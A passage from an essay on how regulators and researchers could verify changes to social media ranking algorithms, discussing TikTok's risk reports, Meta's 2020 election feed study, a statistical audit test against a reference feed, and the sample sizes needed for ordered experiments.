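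Even complete records show only what the company did. Article 40 doesn't oblige it to try another ranking so that a researcher can see what would happen.

### TikTok's evidence on repeated videos

In its 2025 risk report, TikTok calls the risk behind the Commission's November finding "Concentrated Content". Its main remedy is dispersion, a system that spreads similar videos out. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) points out that TikTok doesn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates. TikTok says only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

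TikTok gave one rating to a whole category that also includes extended use and social comparison. It rated the risk medium-high before its countermeasures and medium after them. To support the lower rating, it cited removals of videos that broke its rules. Between July 2024 and March 2025, it responded to user reports by removing 20,766 videos under its policy on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, call such totals impossible to interpret.

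The totals also don't measure dispersion, which applies to videos allowed on the platform. Even if TikTok removed all 78,091 rule-breaking videos, a teenager could still see just as many permitted videos about sadness in a row.

TikTok judged its user tools by how many people had adopted them. As of March 2025, 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords. The figure shows that many people wanted to see less of something, but it doesn't measure whether they did. Someone who filters out "diet" may still see the same kind of video under "what I eat in a day".

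TikTok could have produced a useful figure by taking people who had just watched several videos on a sensitive theme and counting how many of the next 100 videos it recommended to them were on the same theme, with dispersion switched on for one random group and off for another. It would have needed to report the results separately for minors and adults, and to give results for the people who saw the most repetition as well as the average. Suppose that without dispersion, 950 of 1,000 users see two such videos in every hundred and the other 50 see 40. If dispersion reduces the number to one for the 950 users but changes nothing for the other 50, the average falls by about a quarter, from 3.9 to just under 3, although the people most at risk have gained nothing.

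TikTok has run comparisons like this. In the one described earlier, it withheld safeguards against repetition from a control group. Chapman and Steinberg also found evidence in US court documents that TikTok had tested its screen-time tools on randomly chosen groups. The tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 minutes at weekends.

Those documents show something adoption figures could not, which is that TikTok's leaders accepted the screen-time tools on condition that they reduced use by no more than 5%. For a teenager who spends 242 minutes a day on the app, roughly the threshold for the heaviest tenth of teenage users, that is 12 minutes. Some of the documents are several years old, and they mainly concern American users and mostly support the plaintiffs' arguments, so TikTok may have evidence that makes the limit look more reasonable. But they show why an auditor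 should ask what conditions a safety measure had to meet before launch, since a company that limits the commercial cost of a measure may also limit its benefit.

Other companies' reports have similar gaps. Chapman and Steinberg found that the first two years of risk assessments lacked metrics for judging whether measures worked. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive change between the first and second rounds in how platforms dealt with risks to elections and civic discourse.

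### When the comparison feed changes

Even with randomly assigned groups, an experiment may not show how a feed normally works if the platform changes the feed during the study. In Meta's disputed 2020 election study, Guess and colleagues compared a chronological Facebook feed with the ordinary one from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the ordinary feed. But during the experiment, Facebook made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the ordinary feed, intended to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election.

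In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues examined the effect using a separate set of Facebook data on views of news links. They found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% around the time of the changes, and concluded that the emergency measures might account for a considerable part of the difference Guess and colleagues had found.

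A rough calculation shows how much the emergency measures could have affected the result. For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the ordinary feed had 59, a gap of 41%. If the measures had cut the ordinary feed's amount by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have had about 78 units without them, and the gap would have been 22%. But the period that Bagchi and colleagues identified began on 3 November and covered only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Adjusting for that gives a gap of about 32%. On either assumption, Facebook's ordinary ranking would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed without the measures, but by less than the published result suggested.

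These figures combine two different measures. Guess and colleagues counted all posts by users with two or more reports for untrustworthy content, while Bagchi's team counted news links from outlets with poor ratings for factual reporting. A surge in election misinformation may also have distorted the estimate of 24%. Guess and colleagues have a partial defence, since they wrote in their original paper that their results might have been different with another ranking system. That caveat is fair, but readers could not tell from it that the system had changed partway through.

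None of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, which answers two academics who took part in the collaboration with Meta, treats this omission as a problem of industry control. False claims of voter fraud gave Facebook an obvious reason for the measures, and the timing of the measures doesn't show that it wanted to influence the study. But Bagchi and colleagues are right that a company could change its feed to look better while researchers were watching. Companies don't register changes to their algorithms the way academics register experiments in advance. The public still doesn't know when Facebook made most of the 63 changes or what each one did, so nobody can fully correct the result.

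A regulator checking compliance with a mandate would face the same difficulty, and could reduce it by keeping two comparison groups. One random group of users would keep the ranking from before the law, and another would keep the ranking the regulator approved. Everyone else would get the live feed, which the company could go on changing. Suppose the law is meant to reduce hostile posts. The figures below are invented.

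| Share of hostile posts | Old ranking | Approved ranking | Live feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the law takes effect | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| A year later, if the news is quiet | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| A year later, if there is an election | 20% | 12% | 12% |

In the quiet year, the company has lost three-quarters of the improvement through later changes. In the election year, it has kept all of the improvement, although its live feed contains more hostile posts. A regulator who looked only at the live feed would punish the company that had kept the improvement. The method isn't perfect, because the company must keep retraining the prediction models in all three feeds as new topics appear, and a change in the models can alter a feed even when the weights stay fixed. An auditor would have to check that the company retrained all the models in the same way.

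### A formal test against a reference feed

Sarah Cen and Devavrat Shah of MIT offer a more general way to compare feeds in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*. An auditor runs the platform's ranking system on two inputs, such as two invented users who differ only in their politics, and tests whether the two feeds are too different. One input can serve as the reference. The auditor doesn't need the code or real users' data. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) builds on this idea by comparing what a platform shows each user with a baseline feed for that user.

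The test treats each feed as a random sample from an underlying mix of posts. It estimates the two mixes and fails the platform if they differ by more than chance would usually explain. In the simplest case, the auditor looks at one trait, such as political slant, whose spread is known. The platform then fails if:

(difference in average slant)² ÷ (standard deviation of slant)² ≥ 3.84 × 2 ÷ number of posts in each feed

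The constant 3.84 limits false accusations to 5%. Suppose each feed has 50 posts, slant has a standard deviation of 1, and the feeds' average slants differ by 0.5. The left side is 0.25 and the right side is about 0.15, so the platform fails. With only 10 posts in each feed, the right side would be about 0.77 and the platform would pass with the same difference. A platform can therefore pass because the auditor collected too little data.

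Cen and Shah want the test to limit how far a feed can influence decisions, although the auditor never observes those decisions. They imagine the most gullible possible reader, whose beliefs follow the feed exactly. If even that reader would form much the same beliefs from both feeds, other readers' decisions should barely differ. Their proof assumes that the posts in a feed are independent draws from one distribution of a mathematically convenient type, and the guarantee holds only as feeds become very long.

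The first assumption doesn't hold for real feeds. X spaces out similar posts, and TikTok chooses the next video partly based on how someone reacted to the last one. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) notes that Cen and Shah's model doesn't change over time, and proposes comparing a platform's feed with a reference over a longer period.

The original test would also sometimes miss TikTok's rabbit holes, because it ignores the order of posts. Ten videos about sadness in a row count the same as ten scattered among a hundred. And a platform can pass by making a feed more varied without changing its average. If the standard deviation of slant in the example rose to 2, the left side would fall from 0.25 to about 0.06 and the platform would pass. Cen and Shah see this as a benefit, since it rewards companies for showing people a wider range of views. But a company could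 widen the range by adding the angriest posts from both extremes.

The choice of reference feed matters most. A small difference from a chronological feed shows only that a platform's ranking is close to chronological, which does not mean it serves accuracy or deliberation. To test compliance with a bridging mandate, someone would first have to build a bridging feed good enough to serve as the reference.

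The test also requires running the platform's system on invented users. Test accounts can only approximate this, since nobody can give a new account ten years of history. A regulator would have to order the company to provide access to the system.

### Ordering an experiment

If a law is meant to change how people feel, checking its effect requires comparing people, not just their feeds. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, point out that a real-world experiment on a platform's features generally requires the platform's collaboration, which it rarely gives. A regulator with the power to order randomized tests wouldn't need the platform to agree, but Articles 37 and 40 don't expressly provide for such orders.

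The groups would have to be large. Suppose a new ranking reduces polarization by 0.03 standard deviations, about the size of the pooled effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. A regulator wants an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual 5% test, using two equal groups. The number of people needed in each is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.03² ≈ 17,400

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the effect to 0.015 quadruples the number of people needed, to about 70,000 in each group. Asking everyone the same questions beforehand reduces the number needed. If people's earlier answers had a correlation of 0.8 with their later ones, about 6,300 people in each group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.03.

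Academics struggle to recruit on this scale, but 35,000 people are less than 0.1% of the users of the smallest very large platform. If only one user in twenty answered the survey, the company would have to include about 700,000 users, which is still under 2%. A test that counted repeated videos would need no survey, because the company already records what it shows.

The company would still run the experiment, and it could give the test groups unusually good feeds. Outsiders could guard against this by asking some members of each group to donate their feeds and comparing those feeds with the company's records. The regulator should also choose the groups and the outcomes in advance, and require a dated log of every ranking change.

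For now, the evidence on verification favours regulating features and countable outcomes, such as autoplay or how often a theme repeats, because outsiders can already check these with an account or donated feeds. Sceptics are right that nobody outside a company can currently confirm that it has kept a new objective. But supporters of a mandate can reply that the main obstacle is access, because TikTok and other companies already run the kind of tests that would show this. A year-long trial on one large platform, with comparison groups and an auditor who could see every change, would show whether a regulator could detect a feed gradually returning to maximising engagement.
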